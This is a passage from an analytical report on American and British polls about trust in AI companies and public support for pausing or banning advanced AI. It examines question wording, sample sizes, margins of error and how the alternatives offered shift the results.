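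The institute asked respondents whether they agreed with an explicit claim about trust, so the question presupposes nothing, but it is open to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement is presented. Another statement in the same format provides a partial check. Only 24% agreed that it "doesn't matter to me" whether AI generated what they read or watch, while 66% disagreed. Most respondents were evidently not agreeing with everything, so acquiescence may have added to the 73% but can hardly explain most of it.

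It is harder to tell what people meant by agreeing. Toner could agree because investors and rivals push even well-meaning executives to hurry. A more cynical respondent could agree because she thinks executives lie, and Yampolskiy could agree because he thinks nobody can control a superintelligence, however strict the self-regulation. People who agree don't want to leave AI to the executives, but they could hold either view of the risk.

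The institute changed the wording, the source of respondents and possibly the answer options between the two polls, so the fall from 82% to 73% is not evidence that executives regained any trust.

Another poll wrote distrust of technology companies into one of its answer options. Change Research conducted the *Nationwide Survey* (2023) for the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns to curb large technology companies, polling 1,208 registered American voters online from 28 April to 2 May. Voters chose whether Congress or technology companies should be "the driving force behind AI policies and regulations". The Congress option included the argument that Congress represents the public interest, so the rules would not be "driven solely by the profit motives of technology companies". The other option credited the companies with "deep expertise in AI". Congress received 41% and the companies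 20%, while 39% of voters were not sure.

Voters who chose the companies did not have to accept the remark about profit, so this wording isn't a presupposition either. But voters who wanted Congress in charge had to endorse a flattering description of Congress and an unflattering one of the companies. Someone who admired the companies but still wanted Congress in charge had no suitable answer, which may be one reason so many were unsure. The next question didn't mention the companies' motives, and 54% wanted Congress to take "swift action" to regulate AI. But the alternative had also changed to a warning that regulation would stifle innovation, so we can't attribute the 13-point difference to the missing motive alone.

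### Whom respondents were judging

Two Ipsos polls from the summer of 2023 gave very different pictures of Americans' trust in AI companies. Ipsos' *Few Americans trust the companies developing AI systems to do so responsibly* (2023) reports that 83% of 1,023 adults did not trust the companies to develop AI responsibly, and 15% did. Ipsos conducted that poll from 16 to 18 June, using a panel that it recruits by randomly sampling addresses. Ipsos' *Most Americans want tech companies to commit to AI safeguards* (2023) covers a 24 July poll of 1,000 adults from a non-random online sample. In that poll, 48% agreed that they trusted tech companies to uphold their commitment to developing AI responsibly, and 42% disagreed.

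Trust is very unlikely to have tripled in five weeks. The samples differed, and the July poll asked respondents whether they agreed with a statement favourable to the companies. People tend to agree with statements put to them, which would have raised the figure for trust. The July wording also favours the companies by assuming that they have made a commitment, since even a person who doubts that they will uphold "their commitment" accepts that they have made one. They had just done so in a voluntary agreement with the White House, and the same poll asked about its contents.

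In the June poll, 72% did not trust the federal government to regulate AI, so at least 55% trusted neither the companies nor their likely regulator. Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to distrust the government (88% to 53%), but the two parties distrusted the companies at nearly the same rate.

In ControlAI's October 2023 poll, British voters said how much they trusted technology chief executives to make decisions about AI in the public interest. ControlAI reports that 78% of Conservative, 81% of Labour and 83% of Liberal Democrat voters had little or no trust in them. It gives the overall result only as 12% having "much or little trust", which must be a slip, presumably for "much or some". ControlAI presents these answers as antipathy towards "Big Tech", although respondents were judging chief executives, not whole companies. Someone who doubts that a chief executive puts the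 public first may still have confidence in the company's engineers.

The AIMS survey suggests that people make this distinction. It asked respondents how far they trusted various parts of AI systems, and Pauketat and colleagues found some trust in engineers. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports lower trust in companies, which averaged 3.42 on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). Governments averaged 3.09, the lowest of the six parts compared in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. A poll that asked about companies would therefore find more distrust than one that asked about engineers, and a poll about governments would find more still.

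The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 American adults by telephone from 19 to 23 March 2026. Its main trust question has little to do with either diagnosis. In response, 76% said they could trust "the information generated by AI" only some of the time or hardly ever, but a chatbot can invent a court case even if its developer is honest and able to switch it off. The poll also found that 76% thought businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI. That result isn't specifically about developers, because "businesses" includes any bank or supermarket that uses AI.

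Another Quinnipiac question comes closer. It asked whether the people or organisations leading AI development "represent your interests" or not, and offered a third option, "don't you know enough about it to say?" Only 5% felt represented and 47% did not, while 46% said they didn't know enough. Offering that third option probably affected the result. Among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 64% felt unrepresented, compared with 29% of those who said they knew hardly anything, most of whom declined to judge. Even the 47% were judging whose interests developers serve, and developers who care only about their shareholders might still build a safe product.

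| Poll | Whom respondents judged | What they would be trusted to do | Share without trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, June 2023 | Companies developing AI | Develop it responsibly | 83% |
| Ipsos, June 2023 | Federal government | Regulate AI | 72% |
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | Tech executives | Regulate AI | 82% |
| Ipsos, July 2023 | Tech companies | Uphold their commitment to responsible development | 42% |
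| AI Policy Institute, May 2024 | Tech company executives | Self-regulate the AI industry | 73% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | People or organisations leading AI development | Represent the respondent's interests | 47% |

### Safety over profits, and control

Unusually, the 2023 AIMS survey asked about the companies' priorities and about control in separate questions, both with the possible answers yes, no and not sure. One question was whether respondents trusted the creators of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to "put safety over profits". The other was whether they trusted that "the creators of an AI can control all current and future versions" of it. The Sentience Institute's *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT* reports that 23% said yes to the first question and 27% to the second.

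The remaining 77% and 73% include people who were unsure as well as people who said no. Bullock and colleagues scored a "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7, and the average for the question about profits was 3.19. If 23% said yes, that average means about half said no and about a quarter were unsure. For the question about control, they print an average of 4.84, which must be a mistake, because the average could not have exceeded 4.81 even if everyone who didn't say yes had been unsure. But they also give the average for an index that combines the two questions with a third, and working backwards from it gives an average of about 3.4 for control. That would mean nearly half said no and about a quarter were unsure. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that Americans doubted the creators' ability to keep control about as much as they doubted the creators' priorities.

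The question about profits fits the trust diagnosis well because it concerns what the creators want, though it assumes that safety and profit compete, which a company that sells safety as a feature would dispute. The question about control is harder to classify. "Can" refers to ability, so people who hold the control diagnosis, and think nobody is able to control advanced AI, should say no. But the question also begins with "Do you trust" and names the creators, so someone who thinks that control is achievable but that these companies are too careless to achieve it should say no too.

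The phrase "all current and future versions" can also be read to include versions that other people control because a thief copied them or a customer modified them. A respondent with this in mind could say no while believing that the technology is manageable and the company honest. Another respondent might think that OpenAI manages its present models well but hesitate to vouch for every version it will ever make.

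The survey also includes a statement that humanity will be able to control powerful AI, which does not mention the creators. Comparing answers to the two items would help show whether respondents doubt the creators or the technology. A respondent who agrees that humanity will be able to control powerful AI but does not trust the creators to keep control probably doubts the creators, while one who rejects both more likely doubts the technology. The data are public, so a researcher could count the people in each group.

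Bullock and colleagues instead averaged answers to the questions about profits and control with respondents' general trust in companies to measure "industry trust". They treat the ability to control AI as part of the creators' competence, which is a reasonable reading of the wording. Answers to the three questions were also correlated, although some of that correlation may come from asking about trust each time. The survey that came closest to measuring the two diagnoses separately therefore has a published index that combines them.

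### Who should set the rules

In its June 2026 survey, the AI Policy Institute asked whether government or companies should lead on AI safety standards. It reports that 62% of respondents chose government-led standards and 24% chose company-led ones. Asked whether government review of the most capable models should be required or voluntary, 65% said required and 22% said voluntary.

These results fit widespread distrust of the companies, but voters can choose the government for other reasons. They may want the same rules to apply to every company, or want the rules made by someone they can vote out if the rules are bad. Voters may also choose the companies because they value the companies' understanding of the technology, without thinking them particularly honest. The choice between required and voluntary review depends more directly on trust, since a voluntary system relies on companies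 to submit the models that most need checking.

Neither option fits the strong control diagnosis. Respondents who accept that diagnosis have to choose the less bad option or answer "not sure". When asked who should lead on standards, 14% answered "not sure".

The share choosing the companies was 24%, about the same as the 20% in the Tech Oversight Project's question three years earlier. The government's share was 21 points higher, and far fewer voters were unsure. The two questions differ too much to establish that undecided voters had come to favour the government, since one asked about Congress and policy in general and the other about safety standards.

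### Why distrust need not lead to a ban

The Sentience Institute's announcement links distrust of AI companies to support for a ban. After giving the 23% and 27% figures, the Institute writes that "This translates to widespread support for slowdowns and regulation" and cites the 63% who supported banning AI smarter than humans as an example. All three figures come from the same survey, but they don't show that people supported the ban because they distrusted the companies.

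Bullock and colleagues tested whether trust in the AI industry was linked to support for slowing AI down and for bans. They measured support for bans by averaging responses on smarter-than-human AI, the data centres needed to train it, and sentient AI. After they adjusted for demographic differences and for trust in governments and in AI products, respondents whose industry trust was one standard deviation higher (the typical distance of a score from the average) scored 0.27 standard deviations lower on support for slowing AI down and 0.11 lower on support for bans. When they also adjusted for how dangerous respondents thought AI was, the association with slowing down shrank to 0.14 and the association with bans disappeared.

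Among people who were equally worried about AI, those who distrusted the industry were no more likely to want bans than those who trusted it. Bullock and colleagues suggest that distrust may still increase support for bans indirectly, by making people more worried. A survey taken at one time cannot show whether it does. Their measure also includes the question about control, so it does not measure the trust diagnosis alone.

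The AI Policy Institute's poll of May 2024 shows the same pattern more simply. While 73% agreed that executives can't be trusted to self-regulate, only 50% agreed that it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed". At least 23% therefore distrusted the executives without wanting to stop or significantly slow AI. Democrats distrusted executives nearly as much as Republicans did (72% and 80%), but far fewer of them wanted AI stopped or slowed (43% and 76%). Greater distrust of executives was therefore not the main reason more Republicans wanted to slow AI.

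A person who distrusts AI companies needs at least one more belief to support a ban, for example that no regulator could keep the companies honest, or that the possible harm is too great to risk a single failure of supervision. She also needs some confidence in the government, which would have to enforce the ban. Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted government more were more supportive of bans, even after controlling for how dangerous they thought AI was. The many Americans who trust neither the companies nor the government might see a ban as safer than regulation because it is easier to enforce, or as another rule that companies would evade and officials would fail to enforce.

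People who distrust the companies can support many other remedies. In ControlAI's 2023 poll, 79% of British voters thought tech companies should be liable for harm caused by their technology, and 70% thought the government should have the power to prohibit the release of AI models. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023) polled 1,006 American adults about breaking up big AI companies and about regulating them like public utilities. In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 survey, 68% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans supported protection for whistleblowers at AI companies.

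People can also distrust AI companies without wanting to end the companies' control of powerful AI. The May 2024 poll included a question about open-source models, which anyone can use and alter. According to the question, supporters see open-sourcing as a way to keep power from being "concentrated in the hands of a few entities", while opponents fear bad actors would use the models to build biological weapons. Only 15% of respondents wanted to open-source powerful models, while 56% did not. So at least 29% both agreed that tech executives can't be trusted to regulate themselves and opposed open-sourcing powerful models.

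## How much does support change when the wording changes?

In a June 2026 poll, American voters chose a ban on more powerful AI by 63% to 17% in one question and rejected it by 66% to 21% in the next. The two questions described the ban in almost the same words but offered different alternatives to it. No other wording change in these polls had so large an effect. Adding arguments before the question moved support for a pause by only a few points, but the experiment was too small to measure the effect well. None of the comparisons below varied the explanation of why AI is dangerous.

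### YouGov's pause question

On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about the pause proposed in the *Pause Giant AI Experiments* letter. Respondents first read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, "citing fears of the 'profound risks to society and humanity.'" They then said whether they supported or opposed "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". 69% supported it (41% strongly and 28% somewhat), 13% opposed it and 18% were not sure.

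The preamble mentions risks but not their source. "Profound risks" could come from uncontrollable AI or untrustworthy companies, and a respondent might equally have thought of unemployment or propaganda. The preamble attributes the fears to the signatories, so respondents who opposed the pause could consider them groundless. In the terms used here, the preamble suggests that AI is dangerous without presupposing it, and it contains neither diagnosis.

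YouGov's original question gave only one side of the dispute and backed it with a large number of apparently well-informed people. After feedback on social media and in the press, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April, which included a split-ballot experiment with three wordings. With no preamble, 57% of respondents supported the pause and 22% opposed it. With the original wording, 61% supported it and 19% opposed it. The third version added a sentence to the original wording, reporting that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with "enormous social and economic benefits". With that version, 60% supported the pause and 20% opposed it.

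YouGov concluded that wording "seems to have little effect here, at least for the wording tested".

### What 333 people per wording can show

Dividing 1,000 people among three wordings leaves about 333 for each. The 95% margin on the difference between two groups is

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares supporting the pause and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people. With 57% and 61% support, and 333 people in each group, the margin comes to about 7.5 points. The observed difference was 4 points. The original preamble could therefore have raised support by as much as 11 points, or lowered it by 3, and the result would still be unsurprising. The same goes for the critics' argument. Adding it coincided with a 1-point fall, which is compatible with anything from an 8-point fall to a 6-point rise.

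These figures assume simple random samples. Weighting usually widens the margin of error because some respondents count for more than others. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey had almost the same number of respondents as YouGov's, and the institute reported a margin of 4.2 points, compared with 3.1 for a simple random sample of that size.

If the preamble really raises support by 5 points, an experiment of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in four. YouGov would have needed about 1,500 people per wording to have an 80% chance of finding it. Its first poll had 20,810 respondents, and if YouGov had divided them among the three wordings, the margin of error on each difference would have been under 2 points.

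YouGov's conclusion is still reasonable if "little effect" means that the preamble did not create the majority. Support was 57% without any preamble, with a margin of error of about 5 points, so the claim that most Americans favoured a six-month pause in April 2023 doesn't depend on the technology leaders' endorsement. But the experiment can't show whether mentioning that endorsement raises support by 2 points or 10.

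It is more puzzling that support under the original wording fell from 69% on 3 April to 61% a few days later. That 8-point fall exceeds the margin of error of about 5 points and is twice the largest gap between the three wordings. YouGov describes the 57% support for the bare question as "slightly softer" than the 69% in the first poll, but the difference is 12 points, and support fell by 8 points even when the wording stayed the same.

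The polls also differed in other ways. The second covered only citizens, and press attention to the letter may have faded by then. The questions also came in a different order. In the first poll, respondents had just said how likely AI was to become more intelligent than people. In the second, they had answered questions about the end of the human race, with AI as one of nine possible causes. Those questions could have increased support for a pause, but AI may have seemed less urgent beside the other causes. In the second poll, 66% were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, compared with 46% for AI.

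This order also means that everyone who answered the question without the preamble had recently considered whether AI might wipe out humanity, which is a more alarming thought than "profound risks to society and humanity". If those earlier questions had already influenced people, adding the preamble would have changed their answers less, and the experiment would have understated its effect.

When Pauketat and colleagues repeated the original pause question in their AIMS survey between May and July 2023, support was back at 69%, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. Identical wording had produced results 8 points apart within about four months. If two pollsters use different wordings and their results differ by less than that, the difference is weak evidence that the wording affected support.

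### Lower support from Rethink Priorities and Ipsos

Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises charities and their funders, adapted YouGov's question later in April 2023 and found that 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. Its report gives the date of the poll as 14 April in one place and 21 April in another.

To discourage respondents from giving the answer they think the researcher wants, Rethink Priorities replaced "more than 1,000" technology leaders with "some" and added the opposing view of "other technology leaders". It suggests that this more neutral wording may explain the lower support. That is possible, but YouGov's balanced wording got no less support than its one-sided wording. If the explanation is right, the relative authority of the two sides may matter more than whether the question includes a counterargument. YouGov's balanced question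 set more than 1,000 technology leaders against unnamed critics, while Rethink Priorities' question set some technology leaders against others.

The neutral option may also explain part of the difference, since people with a slight preference can choose it, but it doesn't explain all of it. Compared with YouGov's balanced wording, support was 9 points lower, while the share taking neither side was only 4 points higher and opposition was 5 points higher.

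The samples differed as well. Rethink Priorities recruited 2,444 people through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in research, and used a statistical model to estimate how the whole adult population would have answered. It concludes that support for a pause is "robust across different framings and surveys". Supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in every version. They may not have been a majority, though, because the 51% estimate has a margin of error of about 2 points, even before allowing for errors in the model.

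In an Ipsos survey from the same month, 44% supported a different proposal, a temporary government ban on using AI in the country until people understood the technology better (Jackson, Feldman and Mendez, *How Do Americans Feel About Generative AI?*, 2023). Ipsos surveyed 1,008 adults from its randomly recruited panel from 20 to 24 April, with a margin of error of 3.3 points (Ipsos, *Americans hold mixed opinions on AI*, 2023).

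The Ipsos ban differs from YouGov's pause in four ways. It would stop people from using AI, while the pause would stop researchers from developing more of it. In the same survey, 20% of Americans had used an AI chatbot in the past month, so the ban would have taken away something they already had. It also covers all AI systems, while YouGov's pause covered "some kinds". The government would impose the ban, whereas YouGov's respondents could imagine researchers pausing voluntarily. Rethink Priorities found no party difference on its pause question but a clear one on regulation by a federal agency, and suggests that respondents may have had a voluntary pause in mind. Finally, the Ipsos ban would last until an unspecified improvement in understanding, while YouGov's pause would end after six months.

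That condition also brings the Ipsos item closer to the control diagnosis than the pause questions are. It assumes that people do not yet understand AI systems well enough, which is one of the usual reasons for thinking that they cannot control them. The item has both the strongest hint of the control diagnosis and the lowest support, but this does not show that the hint put people off, because the ban would also have taken much more away from them than a pause.

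| Survey, April 2023 | Proposal | Argument before the question | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | Six-month pause on some development | Technology leaders' letter | 69% | 13% | 18% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Same | None | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Same | Technology leaders' letter | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Same | Letter and its critics | 60% | 20% | 20% |
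| Rethink Priorities | Pause on some AI research | Some technology leaders for, others against | 51% | 25% | 24% |
| Ipsos | Temporary ban on using AI | None reported | 44% | Not reported | Not reported |

Jackson and colleagues say their results show that Americans want "some AI regulation, but no bans". This is fair in that no majority supported a ban, but 44% is a lot of support for taking away every AI system in the country. They publish only the share in favour, so it isn't clear how many of the other 56% opposed the ban and how many had no view.

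Polls can get different results even when their wording is closely matched. Rethink Priorities asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 70% said yes. It modelled the question closely on one that Monmouth University asked in January 2023, when 55% were in favour. That 15-point gap is larger than the one between YouGov's balanced pause question and Rethink Priorities' version of it. Between the two regulation polls, OpenAI released GPT-4 and the Future of Life Institute published its letter, so some of the gap may be a real change of opinion.

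### "Slower" or "stopped"

The answer options can affect support more than any wording that comes before them. In its May 2024 survey, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,053 people whether it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed". Half agreed, 33% disagreed and 17% were not sure. Four questions later, the same people had to say whether progress should be going faster or slower, and 83% chose "slower".

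Only part of that 33-point difference comes from the answer format. The statement proposed something drastic, while "slower" is only a direction, so a person who wants AI companies to slow down a little can consistently reject the statement and choose "slower". At least 16% of respondents must have done so, because 33% disagreed with the statement and only 17% later chose "faster".

The rest of the difference arises because the question offered only two answers. Respondents who were content with the current pace, or didn't know what it was, could not say so. The 2023 AIMS survey, which also offered "fine" and "not sure" as answers, gives a rough idea of how many people that describes. According to the Sentience Institute's summary, 49% said AI development was too fast, 2.5% said it was too slow, 30% said the pace was fine and 19% were unsure. If the AI Policy Institute's respondents had similar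 views a year later, the 83% who chose "slower" would include about 34 points from people who were content or undecided.

The two-answer format also hides much of a political difference. Republicans were 33 points more likely than Democrats to agree with the statement about stopping or significantly slowing AI. When both groups had to choose between faster and slower, 90% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats chose "slower", a gap of 8 points. Someone citing this survey could therefore report either a large partisan gap or broad agreement, depending on the question.

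Agreement statements have a different weakness, acquiescence, which is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Its effect can be estimated from the AIMS survey, in which 71% agreed with a statement supporting regulation to slow AI and 37% agreed with a reversed statement opposing it. If acquiescence adds the same number of points, *a*, to both figures, and true support is *s* with everyone else opposed, then *s* + *a* = 71 and (100 − *s*) + *a* = 37, so *a* is 4 and *s* is 67.

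On this estimate, acquiescence raised support for slowing AI from 67% to 71%. The estimate assumes for convenience that acquiescence adds equally to both statements, which is unproven. Some people may also have misread the negative version, which would make *a* look larger than it is. Still, an increase of about 4 points is much too small to have produced the majority for regulation. The same correction would reduce support for the survey's statement about banning AI smarter than humans from 63% to 59%, although people may agree more readily with an unfamiliar proposal.

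Asking respondents to choose between two positions avoids acquiescence, but the answers are hard to interpret when people could agree with both. In the April 2023 Ipsos survey, 53% chose the statement that an individual company is responsible for ensuring that its AI is "accurate and not harmful", and about 44% chose the statement that the government is responsible for setting rules and limiting risks. Jackson and colleagues report this under the heading that Americans want businesses to regulate AI.

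A person who wants courts to punish companies for harmful products could choose the company option without wanting companies to regulate themselves. Car makers, for example, are responsible for building safe cars, and governments set the rules they must meet. In the same survey, 75% had little or no trust in AI companies to develop their systems carefully and with the public's well-being in mind, so at least 28% of respondents both distrusted the companies and assigned them the responsibility. Those people probably meant that companies have a duty to prevent harm, and perhaps that they should be blamed for it, rather than that they would do the job well.

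### What respondents could choose instead of a ban

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey comes closest to isolating the effect of the alternative offered, because it paired the same ban with two different options. The ban would make it illegal to build AI more powerful than today's until research had proved it safe. "No regulation" would leave users responsible for any illegal activity and place no additional rules on the companies. "Regulatory guardrails" would require developers to adopt safety measures and security standards for their most advanced models.

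According to the toplines, the description of the ban differs between the two questions only in its last words. When the alternative was no regulation, research would have to prove that "these systems" would be safe, and when it was guardrails, the phrase was "these more powerful models". It's hard to see how that could matter. The ban was also listed second in the question about no regulation and first in the one about guardrails. If respondents tend to favour the option they read first, this order should have helped the ban against guardrails, where it lost.

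The same survey contains a parallel pair of questions about banning new data centres in the respondent's own community. Data centres are the large buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI. The wording of the ban was identical in both questions.

| What the ban covers | Alternative | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
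| AI more powerful than today's | Guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| New local data centres | Data centres, no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| New local data centres | Data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |

Support for the AI ban was 42 points lower when the alternative was guardrails than when it was no regulation. The difference was 47 points among Democrats, 41 among independents and 38 among Republicans. The institute says that parts of its survey were split-sample experiments but doesn't identify them. The toplines list no separate sample sizes for these two questions, which suggests that everyone answered both. If so, at least 42% of voters preferred the ban to no regulation but did not prefer it to guardrails. If the institute did split the sample in half, the margin of error on the 42-point difference would still be under 10 points.

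The AI Policy Institute reads the 63% as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition", and the evidence supports this. When the only options are a ban and no regulation, a voter who wants companies to face some rules can only say so by choosing the ban. The same reasoning applies to guardrails, the institute's favoured option. Guardrails beat no regulation by 78% to 8%, and some of that 78% must also have been refusing the unregulated alternative. But guardrails kept most of their support when the alternative was a ban. At least 44% of voters chose guardrails both times, assuming that everyone answered both questions.

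The institute never offered the three policies together. A three-way question would show how many people would choose a ban first, rather than as the better of two bad options. Based on the paired questions, that number is at most about 21%, plus anyone who was unsure when comparing the ban with guardrails.

The guardrails option also bears on the control diagnosis, because it would require developers to prevent AI from "evading human control". A voter who accepts the option as written is choosing a scenario in which somebody can do this. Scher and colleagues would object that nobody knows how, so a law requiring it would be like a law requiring a cure for cancer. The 66% who preferred guardrails have therefore not considered and rejected the argument that guardrails will fail, since the question gave them no reason to consider it. By contrast, a person who holds the trust diagnosis has good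 reason to like the option, since it obliges companies to take precautions they might otherwise skip.

The wording of the "no regulation" option is also slanted. Respondents read that producers would face no additional rules while their customers took all the blame, which people who distrust AI companies would find particularly objectionable. A pollster could instead have described the option as letting companies innovate under existing law. Some of the 63% may have chosen the ban because it was the only way to object to exempting the companies.

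Support for the local data-centre ban fell less, by 19 points, and was still 38% when guardrails were the alternative. People object to data centres for reasons that no AI safety rule would address, such as noise and electricity bills. The guardrails in this version were broader than in the AI questions and could include job protections such as worker retraining, which gave voters worried about unemployment a reason to choose them.

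The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* overstates the poll's topline results in stating that the same facility attracts "majority support once safety guardrails are attached". When voters could refuse the data centre, a plurality of 47% accepted it with guardrails. The majority comes from a different question, in which 73% preferred a data centre with guardrails to one without any AI-specific rules, and voters could avoid choosing either only by answering "not sure".

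The release also reports that 72% of Democrats "would accept a local data center built alongside guardrails". That figure comes from the question with no option to refuse, even though the release explains how much the alternative matters. When Democrats could refuse, 44% did and 44% accepted.

### Does support persist whatever the question?

The AI Policy Institute claims that support for oversight of advanced AI "persists across question framings". As evidence, it cites eight questions on which 59% to 78% of people chose or supported oversight, and supporters outnumbered opponents by at least five to two on every question.

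The eight questions cover different policies, including mandatory standards, government-led standards and a formal review of new models, so the 19-point range reflects both the effect of wording and people's preferences among policies. For instance, 59% supported having government experts test advanced models before release, while 71% supported a bill requiring companies to test their most powerful systems before release. The company tests would be compulsory, while the item about government experts described cooperation between the government and the companies. That difference may have outweighed any distrust of companies. Respondents also read different objections to each proposal.

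None of the eight questions compared oversight with anything stricter. The five forced choices offered a lighter approach as the alternative, and the other three asked about a single proposal. The omission matters because the same survey shows how much support a policy can lose when people are offered a more attractive alternative. The institute also tested a stricter alternative. Support for mandatory standards was 78% when the alternative was no regulation and still 66% when it was a ban.

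The claim therefore holds for oversight of AI models in general, but the data-centre questions add one qualification. Support for a regulated data centre fell 26 points, from 73% when the alternative was an unregulated data centre to 47% when the alternative was no data centre. As the institute points out, the regulated option still came first, but it no longer had a majority.

The AI Policy Institute observes in its web summary that "the size of the oversight majority depends on the question." For a ban, whether there is a majority at all also depends on the question. Within one survey, conducted over two days, the share choosing to prohibit more powerful AI was either 21% or 63%, depending on the question.

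Neither figure is the true level of support, and which one is more useful depends on the alternative to a ban. A legislator deciding between a ban and a workable system of standards should give more weight to the 21%, but the 63% would be the better guide if Congress were deadlocked on standards and the realistic choice were a ban or nothing. Polls that only ask whether people support or oppose a ban leave respondents to imagine the alternative, so two people with the same views may answer differently because one imagines strict regulation and the other imagines none.

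### No experiment varied the diagnosis

None of these comparisons shows how support would differ if one group of respondents read that nobody can control advanced AI and another read that the companies building it put profit first. YouGov varied who endorsed the pause and whether they had critics. The AIMS researchers reversed the direction of a statement. The AI Policy Institute changed the alternative to the pause, which changed the promise of control along with everything else in the guardrails option, so its comparison can't isolate the effect of a diagnosis.

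Two other pollsters also tested changes in wording, but their results don't show how much support for a pause or ban depends on it. In 2018, the Centre for the Governance of AI asked Americans whether they agreed that the technology "requires careful management", using versions of the statement that named AI, robots, or both. The share who agreed did not differ significantly between the three versions. However, overall agreement was 83%, and people would probably say the same of most powerful technologies. With agreement that high, the statement was a poor test of whether changing a word affects the answers.

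America's New Majority Project, an American polling organisation, asked people twice how fast they wanted AI development to go. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 33% preferred policies that would let Americans develop it as quickly as possible. The project calls this "a 14% increase" on the answers to the same question earlier in the survey. If that means 14 percentage points, the initial share was 19%; if it means a proportional rise, it was about 29%. Because the same people answered before and after the argument about China, some may have guessed which answer it was meant to encourage. The argument also concerns a drawback of slowing down rather than the source of the danger.

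Some indirect evidence suggests that naming a source of danger matters. Early in YouGov's second poll, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about the possible end of the human race. Later, 66% were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons causing it, and 66% about a world war causing it. These answers are inconsistent if people answer literally, because anyone who fears extinction by nuclear weapons fears extinction, but a specific cause gives people something to picture. YouGov cites the result as an example of the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific event likelier than a general one that includes it.

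A preamble about how AI could escape control, or about reckless companies, might raise concern in the same way. But YouGov asked about worries rather than policies, and it always asked the general question first. How a question describes AI may have similar effects. When Monmouth University described it as "computers that can think for themselves", only 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. A few months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% did. Rethink Priorities suggests that Monmouth's description encouraged people to imagine hostile machines, although its own survey also offered more gradations of good and harm.

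A direct test would not be difficult. It could use two versions such as these:

> *These questions are invented.* **Control version:** Nobody has found a way to control AI that is smarter than humans. Should the government ban companies from building it for now, or allow it under mandatory safety standards?
>
> **Trust version:** The companies trying to build AI that is smarter than humans put profit ahead of safety. Should the government ban companies from building it for now, or allow it under mandatory safety standards?

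A third group would see the same choice without an opening sentence. Someone who accepts the control sentence has a reason to doubt that safety standards can work, and so to move towards the ban, while accepting the trust sentence is a reason to want standards that companies cannot ignore, which need not mean a ban. If about 21% chose the ban without an opening sentence, as in June 2026, a pollster would need roughly 1,100 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point rise.

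## Does support for a pause or ban show why people want one?

Majority support for a ban doesn't show why people want one, even when the question states a reason. Pollsters have also asked people directly about their reasons, but respondents endorse most of the reasons on any list at similar rates, and the ranking changes with the form of the question. An experiment could identify their reasons better, but it would need several times as many people as an ordinary poll.

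### From support to reasons

The inference from support to reasons has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A majority supports the ban.
2. The question gave reason R for the ban.
3. Therefore a majority accepts R.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, because the argument also assumes that people who reject R would not have supported the ban. The poll provides no evidence for this assumption, since respondents cannot answer "yes, but not for that reason".

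Consider an invented population of 100 adults, in which nobody has more than one reason for wanting a ban on superintelligence:

- 24 want a ban because they think nobody could control it.
- 22 want a ban because they distrust the companies building it.
- 18 want a ban because they expect it to take their jobs.
- 36 don't want a ban.

Suppose 64% of the public supports a ban on advanced AI, 24% thinks such AI is uncontrollable, and 22% distrusts the companies developing it. A pollster tells half the respondents that nobody knows how to control such AI and the other half that its developers put profit ahead of safety, then asks both halves about a ban. If each half has the same mix of people as the public and nobody changes their mind, support is 64% under either wording. Someone who saw only the first result might wrongly report that 64% of the public thinks advanced AI is uncontrollable,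 and someone who saw only the second might wrongly report that 64% distrusts the companies.

The wording doesn't separate people who support a ban for different reasons, because it only adds a reason to support one. Someone who fears for her job still has that fear after reading that AI is uncontrollable. To learn whether a reason matters to her, the pollster would have to remove it and see whether she still wants the ban.

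People often have several reasons for supporting a pause or ban, which makes it even harder to infer their reasons from their support. If someone has three worries, and any one of them would be enough to make her support a ban, she will still support it after losing two of them.

Suppose instead that the wording had an effect, and support was 57% without the sentence about control and 64% with it. The sentence would have raised support by a net 7 points, but that increase would not show why 57% were in favour without it.

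### Reasons rated from a list

In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, respondents rated six possible reasons not to develop superhuman AI on a scale from "very good" to "very bad". The table shows the share who rated each reason very or somewhat good, for all adults and for three groups based on their scores on the quiz about what AI can already do.

| Reason not to develop superhuman AI | All | High scorers | Moderate scorers | Low scorers |
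|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI becoming impossible to control | 66% | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Potential human extinction | 66% | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Power concentrated in whoever creates it | 65% | 75% | 65% | 48% |
| Replacing human decision-making | 65% | 75% | 65% | 49% |
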